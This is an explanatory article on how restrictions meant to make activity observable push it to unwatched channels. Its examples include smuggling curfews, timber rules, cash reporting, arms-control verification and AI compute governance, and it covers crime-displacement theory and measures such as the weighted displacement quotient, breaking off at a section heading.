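# Displacement of activity when a restriction makes it observable

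## What does it mean to restrict an activity so that it can be seen?

An observability restriction is a rule on when, where, how or through whom an activity may occur, intended to make breaches easier to detect. The conduct it forbids is often harmless. For example, an air taxi flying after dark hurts nobody, but a government with few interceptors may ground all air taxis at dusk so that any aircraft still flying stands out. Governments have applied the same idea to timber lorries, cash and nuclear missiles, and it could also apply to the computing behind artificial intelligence. But smugglers and cheats know the rule too, and while some stop, others switch to a place, time or method that nobody watches, which criminologists call displacement.

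### A curfew and a radar screen

Where smugglers use light aircraft, radar operators can see every plane but not its cargo. They can compare each track with the flight plans that pilots have filed. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Peru Investigation Report* (2001), controllers in Peru treated any aircraft they could not "sort" in this way as a suspect. But lawful pilots forget to file plans, and smugglers can file them. A curfew keeps lawful aircraft out of the sky, which makes smugglers' planes easier to identify. According to the same report, Peru's air force enforced evening curfews at airfields in drug-trafficking areas under a 1992 decree.

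Suppose 100 small aircraft fly on a typical night and 5 of them carry contraband. A radar track picked at random then has a 5% chance of being a smuggler's. If patrols can intercept seven aircraft a night, they will find about one smuggler every three nights (7 × 0.05 = 0.35 a night). Now the government imposes a curfew. All but 2 of the lawful pilots obey, and the smugglers ignore it. Seven tracks remain and 5 are smugglers', so the chance rises to 5 in 7, or 71%. With the same radar and the same seven intercepts a night, patrols can now reach all five smugglers.

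In symbols, with U for the unlawful flights in the restricted hours and L for the lawful ones:

chance that a track is unlawful = U / (U + L)

The curfew works by cutting L from 95 to 2, so it depends on the obedience of people who were never its target. If exemptions and bad habits kept 40 lawful planes in the air, only 5 of the 45 planes flying, about 11%, would be targets, and most intercepts would again be wasted.

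U can also change. Suppose 4 of the 5 smugglers switch to boats on the river. The screen now shows 2 lawful strays and 1 smuggler, so 1 track in 3 is unlawful. A track is still a far better lead than at 5%, but the radar gives no information about the other four shipments, and interdiction (stopping, seizing or destroying a shipment or vehicle on its way) has to start again on the water. The radar would also show the same drop, from five unlawful night flights to one, if those four smugglers had quit.

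The night sky is the monitored channel here, meaning the route, place, time, category or method that the restriction lets an observer watch. The river is an unmonitored channel, another way of doing the same thing, which the observer sees poorly or not at all. Daytime flying can also be an unmonitored channel, even with the radar running. If 400 small aircraft already flew by day, and the 93 pilots who obey the curfew and 4 smugglers join them, only 4 of the 497 daytime tracks belong to smugglers. The obedient pilots add to the daytime traffic, so the curfew makes smugglers slightly harder to pick out by day.

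### The main forms

Some forestry laws limit the hours when forest products can be moved. Suriname bars their transport between 7 p.m. and 6.30 a.m. and makes transporters report at forest guard posts, according to FAOLEX's entry on the *Decree of the Minister of Natural Resources No. 207/9961 of 2000*. The *Forest Produce Transport Rules 1975*, as summarised in FAOLEX, require a transport pass and forbid moving timber on land between sunset and sunrise in what was then Pakistan's North-West Frontier Province. A lorry carrying logs at midnight breaks either rule, whether or not anyone stole the logs. The Pakistani night ban, at least as the entry summarises it, covers only land, so a timber thief who can use a river is in the same position as the smugglers above.

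Other rules designate a route or a site. The US regulation *Landing requirements for certain aircraft arriving from areas south of U.S.*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires pilots of these aircraft to give notice and land at the listed airport nearest to where they cross the border or the coast. The list had 32 airports in August 2026. Unless it is exempt, such a plane breaks the rule by landing on a ranch airstrip, whatever it is carrying.

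A reporting threshold leaves people free to act but requires someone to file a record of any activity above a certain size. US financial institutions report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has lowered the threshold to $1,000 for businesses such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico, from September 2026 to March 2027 (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). FinCEN also encourages those businesses to report customers who seem to be structuring, which means splitting an activity so that each part stays below a reporting threshold.

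Reporting thresholds expose illegal activity much less than curfews do, because lawful customers have no reason to avoid large cash transactions. Orrick (2026), a law firm, describes a letter in which US lawmakers put the number of these cash reports at about 21.5 million for 2025 and cited a 2024 Government Accountability Office finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of such reports. In the formula, L stays very large, so a report by itself is weak evidence. A missing report that should have been filed, or a series of deposits just under the threshold, is stronger evidence.

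Compulsory identification requires a mark on the object itself. British Columbia's *Timber Marking and Transportation Regulation* (1997) has separate marking requirements for timber in storage, on land and on water, so people cannot avoid the rule by moving timber by raft instead of lorry. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union applied a similar rule to mobile intercontinental missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two sides listed the missiles' serial numbers in a shared database, which inspectors could check against the missiles they found at a base. A missile whose number did not match the database was a sign of cheating, even if the inspectors did not know how many missiles the other side had built.

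START also relied on declared facilities. Each side told the other where its limited weapons were, and gave at least 24 hours' notice before a mobile launcher left for a new base. Moving a launcher to a new base without notice would have breached the treaty even if the total was under the limit. Arms controllers call such provisions "collateral constraints". The Congressional Research Service includes among them the duty to keep all restricted forces in specified places.

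The same forms of restriction would fit artificial intelligence. Engineers count the compute (computing resources) used to train an AI model in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A law could set a reporting threshold in FLOP, or confine large training runs to declared data centres. It could also restrict deployment, which means making a trained model available for use by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that made it. A developer that deploys a model through its own servers has a log of what customers do, but it has no such log for an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download and run on any hardware.

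### How this differs from a plain ban

A plain ban forbids a harm without providing a way to detect it. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on December 31, 2012, but the treaty had no verification provisions and no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. The Congressional Research Service points out that each side declared its own number and had no means to confirm the other's.

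Legal scholars have studied a criminal-law counterpart to the observability restriction. Bystranowski and Mungan (2022), in *Proxy Crimes*, define a proxy crime as conduct that is not wrongful in itself but that the state punishes to reduce harm from some other activity. Possession of burglary tools is the standard example. Jeremy Bentham had already written of "presumed offences", noting that English law made it a serious crime to rub out the marks on shipwrecked goods, since hardly anyone but a thief would do so. Drunk driving falls outside the definition because it is dangerous on average, so society wants less of it for its own sake, which is not true of night flights.

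The burglary-tools cases also show where such rules go wrong. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction of a man whose car had contained a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a hacksaw. The statute covered any tool that might reasonably be used in a crime. Bazelon reversed because tools like these have many lawful uses, so possessing them is weak evidence of intent. This corresponds to L in the formula. Breaches of a restriction are informative only if innocent people can comply without much trouble, and mostly do.

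Bystranowski and Mungan expect that when the state outlaws conduct that makes a crime easier or cheaper, some offenders will stop that conduct but still commit the crime, with more difficulty or expense. Others will find the crime too difficult or expensive and give it up.

### What counts as displacement

That split gives the two central terms. Displacement is activity that leaves the monitored channel because of the restriction and continues elsewhere. Deterrence is activity that stops because of the restriction and does not continue elsewhere. Most real rules will produce some of each, so it helps to have a ratio:

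displacement share = rise in other channels caused by the restriction / fall in the monitored channel

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes a hypothetical response that removes 100 crimes from one area and adds 50 in another, a displacement share of 0.5. The Center calls this displacement "benign" because total crime has fallen by 50, and reserves "malign" for shifts that make matters worse, such as from theft to violent crime. When a rule is meant to make activity visible, this accounting leaves out a further loss, because even if the displacement is benign, the 50 displaced crimes may now happen where nobody counts them.

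Germany's motorcycle-helmet law was not aimed at thieves, but it made a thief without a helmet easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*. Over the same years, car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts rose for a while and then dropped below their old level. If the law caused the whole rise in car thefts, the displacement share is 6,000 / 100,000, or 6%. That assumes car thefts would otherwise have stayed flat, which nobody can observe directly.

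Sometimes the activity also falls in places or channels that the restriction does not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For instance, river smuggling might decline after a flight curfew because boatmen wrongly assume that the police have started watching them too.

Concealment within the monitored channel is one of several changes that are easy to confuse with displacement. A pilot who still flies at night but stays low to avoid radar is concealing his flight, and a better radar would detect him. Smugglers who switch to boats have been displaced, because no improvement to the radar would detect them. Structuring resembles concealment, since the customer may use the same counter and the same cash. It still counts as displacement because the observer sees only transactions above the threshold, and the customer no longer makes any of those.

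A restriction can also change what gets recorded without changing what people do. When a $1,000 reporting threshold first applies to a currency exchange, a customer who has changed $3,000 every month for years starts to appear in the files. The number of reports rises, although her conduct is the same. When a threshold rises, the number of reports falls, again without any change in conduct.

Displacement also requires that the restriction cause the change in activity. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, gives the example of an offender who meets a barrier but commits a different crime because it pays better. The barrier did not cause the switch, although the crime figures would look the same as if it had.

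### The kinds of displacement

Criminologists usually count five or six forms of displacement. Barnes traces five of them (time, place, target, method and type of offence) to a 1976 article by Thomas Reppetto, and credits Robert Barr and Ken Pease with adding the sixth, a change of actor, in 1990.

Crime is displaced in time when a pickpocket waits for the police patrol to end (European Crime Prevention Network [EUCPN], 2022). It is displaced in place when a street drug market moves from a residential district to a remote one. Offenders may also change their method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes robbers who attacked the new protective barriers in British post offices with sledgehammers, with little success. Offenders may also change the type of offence, as when a car thief takes up carjacking.

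Steering-column locks in Britain provide a stark example of displacement between targets. From 1970, all new cars sold there had to have the locks. New cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves turned to older cars without locks. Looking only at new cars would therefore have made the locks seem much more effective than they were. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run.

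The kinds combine. A smuggler who trades a night flight for a riverboat has changed both method and route.

Some sources say displacement between actors occurs when police arrest one dealer and another takes over his corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this replacement, and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make to keep offending themselves. That distinction makes sense for studying offenders, but it fits less well where a rule restricts an activity to certain intermediaries. If a government makes licensed money changers report their customers and the customers go to unlicensed ones, the business has left the monitored channel even though no money changer has moved.

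Definitions of displacement also differ on how soon the later crime must happen. One study of burglars counted a man as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. Barnes contrasts this with the view that any later crime counts, so that an offender either gives up crime altogether or is displaced. The same burglars could show almost no displacement under the first definition and almost total displacement under the second.

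## When does the activity move instead of stopping?

A smuggler who can no longer fly safely at night can fly anyway, send the goods by river or give up the trade. Economists treat this as an ordinary choice in which he weighs gains against losses. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker added in a footnote that it also depends on the chance of conviction and the punishment for competing offences, because offenders substitute one offence for another.

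### A model of the choice

Suppose an actor gains b from the activity. If he uses channel j, he loses c_j to fuel, delay and spoiled cargo, and he has a probability p_j of being detected and receiving a penalty F.

net gain in channel j = b − (c_j + p_j × F)

The sum in brackets is the full cost of the channel. The actor picks the channel with the lowest full cost, or stops if that cost is more than b.

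Suppose there are 100 smugglers whose gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the penalty if detected is 200. A night flight costs 20 and carries a 5% chance of detection, so its full cost is 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 30. The 70 smugglers who gain more than 30 fly. A river trip costs 68 and carries a 1% chance of detection, so its full cost is 70 and nobody goes by river.

A curfew then raises the chance of detecting a night flight to 50%. The full cost of flying rises to 120, which is more than any smuggler gains, so nobody flies at night. The 30 smugglers who gain more than 70 move to the river, and the other 40 stop smuggling. The displacement share is 30 of the 70 smugglers, or 43%.

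Expected detections fall by 91%, from 3.5 (70 × 0.05) to 0.3 (30 × 0.01), while smuggling falls by only 57%. An official who judged the curfew by the fall in arrests would overrate it. Arrests might also surge briefly, because patrols could expect to catch 35 smugglers if all 70 flew on the first night.

Cheaper river trips make the official's error much larger. If a river trip costs 33 instead of 68, its full cost is 35, so 65 smugglers move and 5 stop. Smuggling falls by 7%, but detections still fall by 81%.

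| Chance of detecting a night flight | Cost of a river trip | Smugglers flying | Smugglers on the river | Expected detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68 or 33 | 70 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 24% | 68 | 32 | 0 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 68 | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 33 | 0 | 65 | 0.7 |

In the 24% row, which describes a milder restriction, flying has a full cost of 68, just under the river's 70, so 38 smugglers stop, nobody moves to the river, and patrols catch more than before. Raising the chance of detection to 50% stops only two more smugglers and sends the other 30 to the river, where patrols catch almost none, so the number of shipments that get through rises from about 24 to almost 30. An official would rarely know the river's cost well enough to stop at 24%, but the example shows that a stricter restriction can be worse than a milder one.

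Heavier penalties, unlike better detection, apply in both channels. Suppose the government leaves the radar as it was and multiplies the penalty by ten. The full cost of flying is again 120, but the river's full cost also rises, to 88, and only 12 smugglers move. This assumes smugglers treat a small chance of a huge penalty like a large chance of a modest one. Becker noted a widespread belief that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher punishment, and showed that this belief implies offenders like taking risks. If they do, the tenfold penalty will deter fewer of them than the example suggests.

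### What makes people switch

The gap between the full costs of the two channels matters most. When gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the restriction empties the monitored channel,

displacement share = (100 − full cost of the new channel) / (100 − original full cost of the old one)

The displacement share approaches 100% as the gap closes, which can happen over time as smugglers learn the river and boatmen buy faster engines. If the cost of a river trip fell from 68 to 33 over a few years, the share would rise from 43% to 93%, and an evaluation in the first year would miss most of the movement.

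The gap has to be compared with what the activity is worth. If all 70 active smugglers gained at least 80 from a shipment, a river route with a full cost of 70 would deter none of them. So a restriction on a very profitable trade can displace nearly all of it, even to a much more expensive route, while the same restriction on a barely profitable trade would end most of it. The gains in this example are invented, but analysts have fitted a deterrence model to real data on smugglers' flights in Peru.

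Switching often also requires a one-off expense, such as a boat or an introduction to someone at the port. An expense of K spread over n trips adds K / n to the full cost of each. Suppose the cheap river, which has a full cost of 35 per trip, also requires a boat that costs 300. A smuggler who expects to make ten trips must gain more than 65 on each to make switching worthwhile, while one who expects to make a hundred trips must gain more than 38. Small operators are therefore more likely to stop when switching has a fixed cost, while large ones tend to switch.

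Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a Philippine customs reform that tightened enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties. The reform applied only to shipments from some countries, so shipments from other countries could serve as a comparison group. Importers used the targeted method less, but many switched to another. Yang found more displacement for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes, as expected if switching had a fixed cost, since importers of those products had more duty to save. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. This does not prove that displacement was total, because a modest fall in avoidance could also be too small to distinguish from zero.

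Displacement is easier if other people already use the second channel for the same purpose. They have paid the fixed costs, so a newcomer can hire a boat instead of buying one. Lawful river traffic also provides cover, as the obedient pilots did for smugglers who switched to flying by day. But if only a few boats are for hire, 30 new customers will drive up the price, and some of them will give up.

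### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Similarly, employers who reward a task they can measure draw effort away from tasks they cannot. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

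In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides his effort between two tasks, and an hour spent on either is equally tiring. The employer can measure only one task, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. With any bonus at all, the worker does best to put all his effort into the measured task. For example, a homeowner can check whether her builder finishes a renovation on time but not how much attention he gives to detail, and the job is worthless to her without some of that attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that her best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for speed. They assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, since otherwise the flat fee would get her nothing.

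A restriction reverses this, because the authority penalizes what it can measure instead of rewarding it. The penalty on night flights makes the river more attractive, although the river itself has not changed.

How far effort shifts depends on whether the two tasks compete. In the general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task is lower if work on it makes the unmeasured task more burdensome, and higher if that work makes the unmeasured task easier. The same reasoning gives one explanation for diffusion of benefits. If the river gangs get their goods from planes that land upstream, air and river transport are complements, so grounding the planes also reduces river traffic. If the planes and boats carry the same goods from the same warehouse, they are substitutes, and grounding the planes puts more goods on the boats.

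Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why an employer might ban something harmless. An office can enforce a rule against personal phone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours. In their model, the employer can only allow or ban each private activity. She should ban those that would take up too much of the worker's time. In one of their diagrams, this means banning an activity that is worth more, for any given amount of time, than one she allows. They expect more such bans in jobs where performance is hard to measure. A flight curfew has a similar rationale.

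The paper's last result suggests that an employer can prevent displacement by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly, since he has no unmeasured task to neglect. A regulator could similarly license firms only for activities it can record, so that they have no unrecorded business to shift work into. But tasks can't always be separated this cleanly. According to the paper, a factory worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care.

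### Random crackdowns

Police rarely have enough officers to watch everyone closely. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that they can sometimes reduce crime by watching an arbitrary group intensively and telling its members so. In the paper's example, half of a population of 100 would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders offend. If half the people in each group have brown eyes and half have blue, the police can instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue. The 25 brown-eyed potential offenders are then deterred and only the 25 with blue eyes offend, so the same number of checks halves the crime rate.

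Eeckhout and colleagues stress that targeting one group for checks works only if offenders cannot easily move to the other. Suppose coloured contact lenses are cheap. The 25 brown-eyed offenders put in blue lenses, and all 50 offend again. If the police keep checking only people whose eyes look brown, they catch nobody, whereas random checks would have caught about 25.

Even when nobody can switch, concentrating the checks helps only when a small risk of being caught deters few people and a large one deters many, as with offenders who give up only when they are certain to be caught. If each increase in risk deters fewer people than the last, police do best to watch everyone equally. The smugglers with evenly spread gains are a borderline case, because each extra percentage point of risk deters the same number until the channel is empty. Concentrating patrols on a channel gains nothing up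 to that point, and any patrols added after it are wasted.

The theory fits the practice of traffic police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. They announced the stretch of highway and the six-hour period in which they would check speeds, but hid the radar machine. On two highways, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of being monitored more than tenfold but reduced speeding only modestly. On the A10, the chance rose from 0.8% to 20%, and the share of drivers who sped fell by 5% to 16% of its usual level, depending on the statistical model. On the A14, the chance rose from 1.7% to 24%, and speeding fell by 8% to 19%.

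Drivers had little reason to change their route or travel time, because almost any detour loses more time than speeding saves. Slowing down by 20 km/h added about three minutes over a 40-kilometre stretch, while the alternative was a country road with traffic lights and a limit of 50 to 90 km/h. Avoiding the announced hours might have meant travelling three hours earlier or later. But Eeckhout and colleagues inferred this from travel times and did not measure displacement, because their data covered only vehicles that passed a radar machine. They did find that speeding on other highways did not fall on announcement days, so the crackdowns brought no diffusion of benefits there.

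When people can easily move their activity, keeping the location of enforcement secret may work better than announcing it. Suppose smugglers can choose between two night-time air routes, each with a cost of 20, and the government has enough radar planes to raise detection from 5% to 50% on one of them. If the government announces which route it will watch, all 70 smugglers take the other. If it chooses the route by a secret coin toss each night, each route has an average detection risk of 27.5% and a full cost of 75, and only 25 smugglers still fly. This stops working if smugglers learn the result or see the radar planes, a problem that also arises with random police checkpoints in India.

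Keeping some watch on the other channel also helps. Eeckhout and colleagues discuss a related model by economist Edward Lazear, in which an examiner tells students that part of the syllabus will not be on the test. They show that cutting checks outside the crackdown to zero is generally not the best policy, and note that the Belgian police kept up unannounced checks. In the smuggling example, raising detection on the river from 1% to 10% would cut the number who move there from 30 to 12.

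### Does displacement defeat the rule?

The model gives a reason to doubt that displacement is always total, as pessimists about law enforcement sometimes claim. Smugglers who flew while the river was open chose flying because it had the lower full cost for them. When the curfew takes that option away, those whose gain is more than the full cost of flying but less than the full cost of using the river will stop. Displacement is total only if there are no such smugglers, either because the two costs are nearly equal or because everyone gains a great deal. Displacement was close to total in the short run with Britain's steering locks, but not with Germany's helmet law.

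The model assumes that people know all their options. If they don't, a restriction could in principle increase the activity it was meant to reduce. A smuggler who has always flown may never have asked what a boat costs. If the curfew makes him ask, he may find that the river was already cheaper and ship more than before.

The opposite mistake is to think that any displacement makes a rule pointless. In the main example 43% of the activity moves, yet there are 40 fewer shipments. What matters is the harm done in each channel. Becker treats the harm from each offence as a separate function of how much of it occurs. If every act in a given channel does the same harm, a restriction reduces total harm when

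displacement share × (harm per act in the new channel / harm per act in the old one) < 1

With a displacement share of 43%, a river shipment would have to do about 2.3 times as much harm as a flight to cancel the benefit. At 93%, it would have to do only 8% more harm.

Average harm can rise even if the river is no more dangerous, because the people who move have the most to gain. The 70 smugglers who flew before the curfew gained an average of 65 each, and the 30 who moved gain an average of 85. If harm is proportional to gain, perhaps because larger cargoes both pay more and do more damage, the curfew reduces harm by 44%, even though it reduces the number of smugglers by 57%.

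Restrictions have other drawbacks too. The curfew stops lawful pilots from flying at night and makes smuggling more expensive. In the example, smugglers spent 1,400 on transport before the curfew (70 × 20) and 2,040 after it (30 × 68). Becker counts resources used in crime as a loss to society, so by his accounting the extra 640 offsets part of the curfew's benefit. But 40 smugglers quit because the river route costs more.

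Sometimes the new channel is worse than the old one. *Displacing corruption* studied a programme of tariff cuts that reduced what importers could save by bribing customs officials. It found that bribes for tariff evasion fell by 60%, but officials turned to other ways of extracting money, and the average bribe per transaction rose by 70%. Much of the corruption had been collusive, with importers and officials sharing the savings, but it became more coercive. Firms that faced a greater risk of coercive bribes were more likely to buy a larger share of their inputs at home. The tariff cuts made an old form of bribery less profitable, not more visible, so this is evidence about substitution in general. Still, counting only the bribes that a reform targeted can make it look more successful than it was.

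The value of displacement also depends on why officials were watching. If the police only want fewer shipments, a curfew that stops 40 smugglers and pushes 30 others onto the river succeeds. If they had been tracking planes to find out who owned the cargo, they have lost their best source of information about the 30 smugglers with the most at stake.

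## How can anyone measure activity that has moved out of sight?

Radar logs, arrest files and customs records contain only the cases that someone noticed:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that a case is recorded

A restriction can change both how much of an activity takes place and how much of it is recorded, so a fall in recorded cases may mean that people have stopped, moved elsewhere or become better at hiding.

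Recorded cases can also rise while the activity falls. In the earlier smuggling example, raising the chance of detecting a night flight from 5% to 24% cut smuggling by more than half but more than doubled detections.

### Cocaine routes to the United States

Researchers at the consulting firm Abt Associates faced this problem when the White House drug-control office, the Coast Guard and the Customs Service asked them whether enforcement deterred cocaine smugglers. *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999* (Layne, Bruen and colleagues, 2001) examined 21 enforcement events. Fifteen were operations at the US border or on the way to it, four were in the producing countries, and two were sets of arrests or deaths of major traffickers.

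To look for displacement, the researchers divided smuggling into 20 combinations of ten geographic routes and two modes of transport, air and sea, and counted the shipments in each combination every month for 108 months. Three combinations never had a shipment, which left 1,836 monthly counts (17 × 108). Events in the producing countries affected every route at once, so the researchers could not use them to study movement between routes. They reported displacement results for 14 operations.

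The counts came from a government database. A shipment was included if someone had seized or seen the drugs, if the activity had no other reasonable explanation, or if there was highly reliable intelligence about it. In 1996 officials began to include less certain reports as well, and the number of events in the database more than quadrupled in a year. In the raw totals, this would have looked like a surge in smuggling. Layne and colleagues kept only the events that met the older standard, which numbered between about 260 and 370 a year from 1992 to 1999.

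They then ran the analysis on two different counts, because each had its own bias. The first included every known shipment, but it depended on how many patrols were out, so extra patrols on a targeted route could hide a fall in smuggling there. The second included only shipments that intelligence had corroborated. Patrol levels affected it much less, but changes in intelligence resources could distort it. It also left so few shipments on some routes that the researchers could not test one of the operations.

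### What the shipment counts showed

For each operation, Layne and colleagues estimated how shipments changed on the targeted routes and on all the others, allowing for the season and each route's long-run trend. If shipments on the other routes rose relative to those on the targeted ones, they inferred that smugglers had moved. Four of the 14 operations passed this test on the intelligence count, and seven on the count of all known shipments. They used a lenient standard of significance, under which about one operation in ten would pass by chance.

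An operation can also pass the test without displacing anyone, which is a more serious weakness. If half the smugglers on a targeted route retire and nobody changes route, shipments elsewhere still rise relative to the targeted route. The estimates for Operation Hard Line, which covered the south-west border, the western Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, look much like this. Converted into percentages, they imply that known shipments fell by 51% on the targeted routes and by 4% elsewhere, with the 4% statistically indistinguishable from zero.

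During River Sweep, which targeted the south-eastern United States and Hispaniola, known shipments fell by 80% on the targeted routes and by 51% on the others. During Gateway, which targeted the area around Puerto Rico, they fell by 48% and 36% respectively. Shipments on the other routes did not rise significantly, at the 5% level, in any of the seven cases. The falls on those routes may not be a diffusion of benefits, because the researchers warned that they had controlled imperfectly for underlying trends. For the same reason, they compared routes with each other instead of requiring an actual rise as evidence of displacement.

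The counts are decent evidence that smugglers avoided some of the targeted routes, but weak evidence about where they went. This is easy to miss because Layne and colleagues say an operation has a "deterrent effect" if it pushes smugglers onto a less desirable route or method, which is displacement in the sense used here.

The data also omitted several other ways smugglers could have moved cocaine. The researchers had too few records of shipments by land or on commercial flights, and the database left out cargo containers. A trafficker who responded to an operation by hiding cocaine in a container would therefore have looked the same in the data as one who had stopped smuggling.

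To fill part of this gap, the researchers interviewed 34 high-level cocaine smugglers in federal prisons, who had made an average of 30 trips each. The smugglers described changing routes or methods quickly when a new operation began, and many followed enforcement in the newspapers. This is more direct evidence of displacement than the shipment counts. But all of them had been caught, and none were from the south-west border.

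### The weighted displacement quotient

Evaluators of local policing often have only a few crime totals from before and after an operation. For such cases Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It compares a target area (A), a nearby area that might receive displaced crime (B) and a control area that should be unaffected (C). With 0 for the period before the operation and 1 for the period after it,

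WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 50 to 60 next door and stay at 200 in the control area. The numerator of the WDQ is 60/200 − 50/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The WDQ is therefore −0.25, which means a quarter of the fall moved next door. When crime in the control area is steady, the quotient is the displacement share with a minus sign.

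If crime fell in the target area relative to the control area, a negative weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) indicates displacement, and a value below −1 means that crime rose more in the neighbouring area than it fell in the target area, with both changes measured relative to the control area. A positive value indicates diffusion of benefits. But the WDQ is also positive if crime rose in both the target and neighbouring areas relative to the control area, so an evaluator first has to check that crime fell in the target area by that measure.

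The WDQ depends heavily on the control area. If the same changes had happened while crime in the control area fell from 200 to 160, the expected counts without the operation would have been 80 crimes in the target area and 40 in the adjacent area. The operation would then have prevented 20 crimes in the target area and added 20 in the adjacent area, so the WDQ would be −1, meaning total displacement.

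The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a measure of how many crimes an operation prevented overall, called the total net effect:

total net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

This is 40 − 10 = 30 crimes prevented if crime in the control area held steady, and 20 − 20 = 0 if it fell.

### Where the quotient goes wrong

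The WDQ can detect displacement only to places the evaluator has listed. If another 20 of the 40 crimes missing from the target area moved across the city, or turned into telephone fraud, the WDQ would still be −0.25, but the true displacement share would be 0.75.

If those 20 crimes moved into the control area instead, the error would be even larger. The control total would rise from 200 to 220, and the WDQ would shrink to −0.1. The total net effect would be 45 crimes prevented, when the real number was 10. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing therefore requires an uncontaminated control area.

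*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) examines crime around five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., during their redevelopment. Cahill looked for displaced crime in two rings around each site, one extending to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. The Milwaukee results were mixed, while those from Washington consistently indicated diffusion of benefits. But Washington's housing authority had scattered the residents across the city, and Cahill had no record of their new addresses. Cahill could therefore use the rings to check whether crime had spilled into nearby streets, but not whether any had moved with the residents to places outside them. Cahill treats the weighted displacement quotient as a descriptive measure, which can indicate that displacement may have happened but not its absolute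 size.

Even displacement to a listed area can be hard to detect among the crimes already there. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green looked for it in a Minneapolis experiment in which police added patrols at 55 small "hot spots" of crime. In one hot spot, calls to the police about crime fell by 49 in a year. The surrounding two blocks had 1,116 such calls. If all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by only 4%, which would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Even if calls arrived at random at a constant rate, a total of that size would typically change by about 47 from one year to the next.

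Weisburd and Green worry that such studies are biased towards finding no displacement. Some crime may move into the surrounding blocks while the patrols discourage other crime there, and if the two effects are equal, the total will not change. Measuring a wider area would include crimes by offenders who travel farther, but also more unrelated crime. Weisburd and Green argue for studies designed from the start to measure displacement, since a good test of whether patrols work may be a poor way to find out where crime went.

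The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing allows the same formulas to be used for any form of displacement, so B could be river smuggling instead of a neighbourhood. But when a restriction makes activity observable, people can move to an unmonitored channel, where they are hard to count. In the earlier example of a curfew and an expensive river route, the true displacement share was 43%. An evaluator who counted detections would find that they fell by 3.5 in the air and rose by 0.3 on the water, and would estimate the share at 9%.

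### Prices

Researchers can also infer hidden activity from its effects on things they can measure. If smugglers stop, or move to a much more expensive route, the street price of their goods should rise. If shipments disappear from a route and the price does not change, the goods are probably still arriving another way at little extra cost.

Layne and colleagues compared each operation with US cocaine prices. Of the seven operations that passed their displacement test on the fuller count, three coincided with higher prices (Hard Line and the paired Border Shield and Gulf Shield) and four did not (Gateway, River Sweep, White Shark III and Two Dozen). The researchers concluded that smugglers' alternative routes had limited the effect on prices. That is plausible, but an operation might also have stopped some shipments permanently without removing enough cocaine to affect the national price.

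Using prices this way assumes that demand is steady and that dealers cannot cover a shortage from stock. It also requires separating the operation's effect from other influences on price. Border Shield and Gulf Shield together raised the wholesale price by an estimated $4.52 per pure gram, while a month of continuous storms raised it by about $4. The price data over-represented the East Coast, and Hard Line's effect appeared only when the researchers built a separate retail series for the states on the south-west border. They also tried several delays between each event and its effect on price and chose the best fit, which makes a chance match more likely.

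Deterrence and costly displacement can both raise prices, so a price rise does not show which one occurred. Farmers' prices, however, are expected to fall when traffickers cannot collect the goods, as they did for coca in Peru.

### Production minus detected flow

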